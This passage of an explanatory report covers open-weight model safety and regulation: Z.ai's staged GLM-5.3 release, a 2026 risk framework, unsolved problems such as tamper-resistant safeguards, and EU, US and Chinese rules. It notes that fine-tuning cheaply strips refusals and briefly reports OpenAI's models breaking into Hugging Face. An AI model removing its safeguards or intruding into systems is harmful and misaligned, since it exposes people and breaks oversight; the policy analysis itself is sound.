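During those eleven days, Z.ai could still have decided not to publish the weights, and keeping that option is the main advantage of releasing a model in stages. But the delay couldn't make the model's refusals harder to remove. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. By 2 September, noze had counted more than 94,000 downloads and several compressed versions made by other people.

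A developer could also release only part of a model, keeping a few layers on its own servers so that nobody could use the model without its cooperation. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and that sending data back and forth slows every reply. Alternatively, a developer could publish an encrypted model that works only with inputs the developer has also encrypted, but current methods can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters.

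### What the 2026 framework asks of developers

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI turned many of these ideas into voluntary guidance, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It applies only to open models near the frontier in dangerous abilities. Tse and colleagues ask developers to do the following:

- **Before training:** filter hazardous material out of the data. Developers should also estimate how much more dangerous the model will be without its safeguards and consider this when choosing its size, because the difference tends to grow in larger models.
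- **Before release:** attack the model by fine-tuning it and altering its weights, give auditors full access, and compare it with tools that are already available. Developers should repeat the relevant tests after any major change to the model or its tools.
- **At release:** decide whether to offer an API, access for vetted users, a staged release or the full weights, and publish enough documentation for outsiders to examine the model.
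- **After release:** look for dangerous modified versions, try to trace copies, and work with the platforms that distribute them.

The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can fully release a green model straight away, but only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone removed the safeguards. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, and a red one cannot be released yet. Tse and colleagues want stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones.

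The framework doesn't specify how much stricter. It relies on a "holistic judgment" of what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could cope. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a company that wants to release its model has a strong incentive to choose green.

Z.ai's advice on documentation would be more convincing if the company had published its own safety results for GLM-5.3. The model card gives scores on 16 benchmarks, but no results from the safety evaluations that delayed the release of the weights or from a worst-case fine-tuning test. Z.ai may have run such a test without publishing it, and the framework came out about three months after the model.

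### Problems without a solution

Casper and colleagues divide 16 unsolved technical problems into five areas. They also checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation, to see which of these areas it mentioned as safety measures.

| Area | Examples of what remains unsolved | Families that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Does it work for hacking, or across many languages? Can a model work out dangerous facts from harmless text? | 6 |
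| Tamper-resistant training | How can safeguards survive determined fine-tuning without making the model worse? | 0 |
| Tests of tampering | Which attacks does a good test need? How can anyone test thousands of modified models? | 1 |
| Staged release | Can a developer share part of a model and keep the rest secure? | 0 |
| Tracing models | How can a watermark survive fine-tuning or quantisation? How can researchers tell which model another one came from? | 0 |

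Only the gpt-oss family had a tampering test. Some developers may have used safeguards without writing about them, and a few mentioned filtering in only a sentence or two. Z.ai mentioned nothing in any of the five areas for its entry, GLM-4.5, so the staged release of GLM-5.3 a year later was progress.

Casper and colleagues think companies currently have little incentive to work on these problems, since even a good safeguard resists tampering only up to a point. Customers are unlikely to pay more for a model that is hard to misuse, and may object if it is also hard to fine-tune. The developer will also rarely find out whether the safeguard worked, because most attempts to break it happen on other people's computers.

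## What does the law ask of open and closed models?

Some governments now require developers to take precautions and disclose information, whether or not customers ask them to. Their rules differ in what a developer must disclose, who gets to read it, and whether publishing the weights changes anything. This was the position in December 2026:

| Jurisdiction | What must developers disclose? | To whom? | Does open release change the duty? |
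|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Technical documentation and a summary of training content; for the most capable models, also serious incidents | The AI Office and companies that build on the model; the public gets only the summary | Yes for smaller models, no for those with "systemic risk" |
| California | A report on each new frontier model, a safety framework, incidents | The public and the state's emergency office | No |
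| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | The public and a new state office | No |
| US federal government | No general duty | Federal buyers can demand documentation | No |
| China | Security assessments of services for the public | The internet regulator | Yes, since the duty applies to services and not to published files |

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose AI model in Europe under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Putting the model up for download counts as offering it, even if the developer is based outside Europe.

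The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives these developers four duties:

- Keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
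- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to produce either set of documentation or appoint a representative. The European Commission (2025) justifies this exemption in its guidelines by saying that open models contribute to research and economic growth, and that a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model has already been fairly transparent. But weights don't necessarily reveal much about the training data, so the copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory. The exemption requires less disclosure than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which also requires the training code and a detailed description of the data.

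The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model without paying. The developer may ask to be credited and may sell optional support. It may not limit the model to research, require an extra licence once a product has a certain number of users, or offer the model only on a website that charges or shows advertisements. Demanding personal data in return for access usually counts as charging for it. The guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions based on objective criteria.

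The plain MIT licence of GLM-5.3-Flash meets these standards. The Kimi K3 licence probably doesn't, because larger hosting businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. The hosting clauses of Ergo and Mistral Large 4 have much the same problem. GLM-5.3 is less clear. Its review of the largest hosts is a security measure, but Z.ai alone decides what the review involves, so the criteria are hardly objective. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

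### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as a risk from a model's "high-impact capabilities" that could do widespread damage, for example to public health or security. The European Commission's *Recital 104* says that transparency and an open licence are then not enough to excuse the developer from its duties. This makes sense, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reduce the harm it could do.

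The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Another recital, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says early information is especially important when a developer plans to release a model openly, because complying may be harder once the weights are out.

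Suppose two American developers each publish a free model under the Apache 2.0 licence in December 2026. The smaller model has 32 billion parameters and learned from 6 trillion tokens. The larger one uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 30 trillion. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token:

smaller model: 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

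larger model: 6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

| Duty | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Exempt | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | Exempt | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | Yes |
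| Testing the model, including by attacking it, and reducing systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft | No | Yes |

If both models were closed, the smaller one's developer would have all of the first five duties, and nothing would change for the larger one. The duty to prevent theft has little effect once anyone can download the weights, but it still matters before release.

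The threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures the amount of training, so it can miss capable models. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token and would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, so Kimi K3 is very probably over it. GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion parameters per token and would need about 42 trillion tokens. These estimates are rough because later stages of training also count. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 in American hacking tests, but it might need only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data unless the Commission designates it.

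People who modify a model rarely take on any of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes far less computing power than that. Fine-tuning the larger model on 300 million tokens would use about one part in 100,000 of what its original training used, so someone who published a version without safeguards would normally have no duties as a model provider.

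### What changed in Europe in 2026?

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

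The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These rules cover particular uses of AI, not models in general. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the regulation didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

The regulation also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer that doesn't intend such use must still take reasonable precautions if the use is foreseeable. If people get around those precautions, the developer must make corrections that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the regulation mentions open-source releases as an example. Regulators may therefore expect less from a developer that can't recall the model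 files it released than from one that can patch its own service.

The AI Office has strong powers to inspect models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office request access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Office can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the examiners did. In urgent cases, the Commission can stop a developer from offering a model even before it has finished investigating. METR's access at Anthropic is similar in some ways, but Anthropic grants it voluntarily.

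For an open model, these powers matter most before anyone can download it, although the Commission can still demand the training records afterwards.

The AI Office has few people to do all this. Its evaluation unit has 36 (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). On 24 August, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains that the office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, wants the office to be more active. The Chinese business outlet Yicai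 reports that he complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For each new model, developers must publish a report on basic matters such as its intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

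Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. In their report on each model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation.

SB 53 has no exemption for open models. Under the law, deploying a model includes letting others modify or copy it, so publishing the weights creates the same duties as opening an API. A large developer may release a risky model under the law, but it has to explain how it assessed and managed the risk. The developer of an open model may have few incidents to report, because it can't see what happens on other people's servers.

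SB 53 probably doesn't cover most current open models. By the same rough estimate, Kimi K3 would have had to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the law's threshold. A separate California law, AB 2013, applies more widely and requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, whether or not they publish the weights.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and no special treatment for open models. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

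The Trump administration opposes many state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court. But the order can't overturn SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### The federal position on open weights

Congress has passed no general law requiring developers to test or document their models before release. CAISI, the government's testing centre, examines American companies' closed models under voluntary agreements. It can test Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without the company's consent, because it can download the weights.

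The government also sets conditions on the AI it uses. The defence authorisation act for 2026 bans DeepSeek's AI from Defense Department systems, and several other agencies have banned the DeepSeek app from official devices. The proposed No Adversarial AI Act would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies generally, with some exceptions. Bans based on who made a model treat an app that sends data to China the same as a copy of the weights on an American server. That is reasonable if the concern is a hidden backdoor, but not if the concern is only where the data goes.

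Federal policy on publishing weights has been inconsistent. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release open models, partly to spread American technology abroad. A year later, the administration was reportedly considering action against open models. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and its broad wording could cover downloading weights. So far, there is no general federal ban on Americans publishing weights or downloading Chinese ones.

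### Why export controls struggle with published files

Export controls work best when someone can refuse a sale. Advanced chips are physical goods made by a few manufacturers, so the government can require a licence before a seller ships them to particular countries or customers. Some chips are smuggled, but a smuggled chip can still be in only one place.

Access to a hosted model is similarly vulnerable because the provider can close accounts. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that June's order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export licence requirement. Lawyers have questioned whether using a hosted model counts as an export, but the order worked because one company controlled every copy.

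Nobody controls access to published weights in this way, and American export regulations generally exclude technology and software that is already public. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but expressly exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. In any case, Kimi K3.1 Pro is not an American export.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from open models if governments apply them at the right points. For example, governments can control weights before an American developer publishes them, or control the supply of chips, since the largest models need expensive servers. But chip controls can also encourage open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve all their users while training their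 next models, which gives them a reason to let others host their models.

### China's unresolved policy

China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. These duties apply to a company that runs a public chatbot, but not to one that only publishes a model's weights. A developer such as Moonshot therefore has duties for its Chinese chat service that don't apply in the same way to the weights it publishes on Hugging Face.

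In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Webster notes that Xi's next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable. Some observers took Xi's call as full support for open weights, but Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. The government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so it evidently considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

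Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this, because people in China have to verify their identity to reach large audiences online and the most capable models need costly hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely reason for a crackdown. Chinese models have become better at hacking since he wrote in August, but Moonshot was still able to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

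China's policy may soon become clearer. On 3 November, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (ifeng, 2026). If those standards cover the release of weights, they would fill a gap in the 2023 rules.

### What the laws leave out

Most of these laws require developers to inform a regulator or publish a summary, and few help users check a claim for themselves. The detailed documentation that the EU requires goes to companies that build on a model, not to the people who use their products. Since August, European law has also required chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI. None of the rules described here makes a hosting provider prove which weights it is running, or entitles a programmer to the reasoning trace behind a faulty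 answer.

Anyone can complain to the AI Office, but a user first needs a reason to think a rule has been broken. For example, users can't check a summary of training content unless the developer publishes the data, as with Olmo 3. The AI Office can investigate whether the summary is accurate, but it generally can't publish evidence that contains business secrets.
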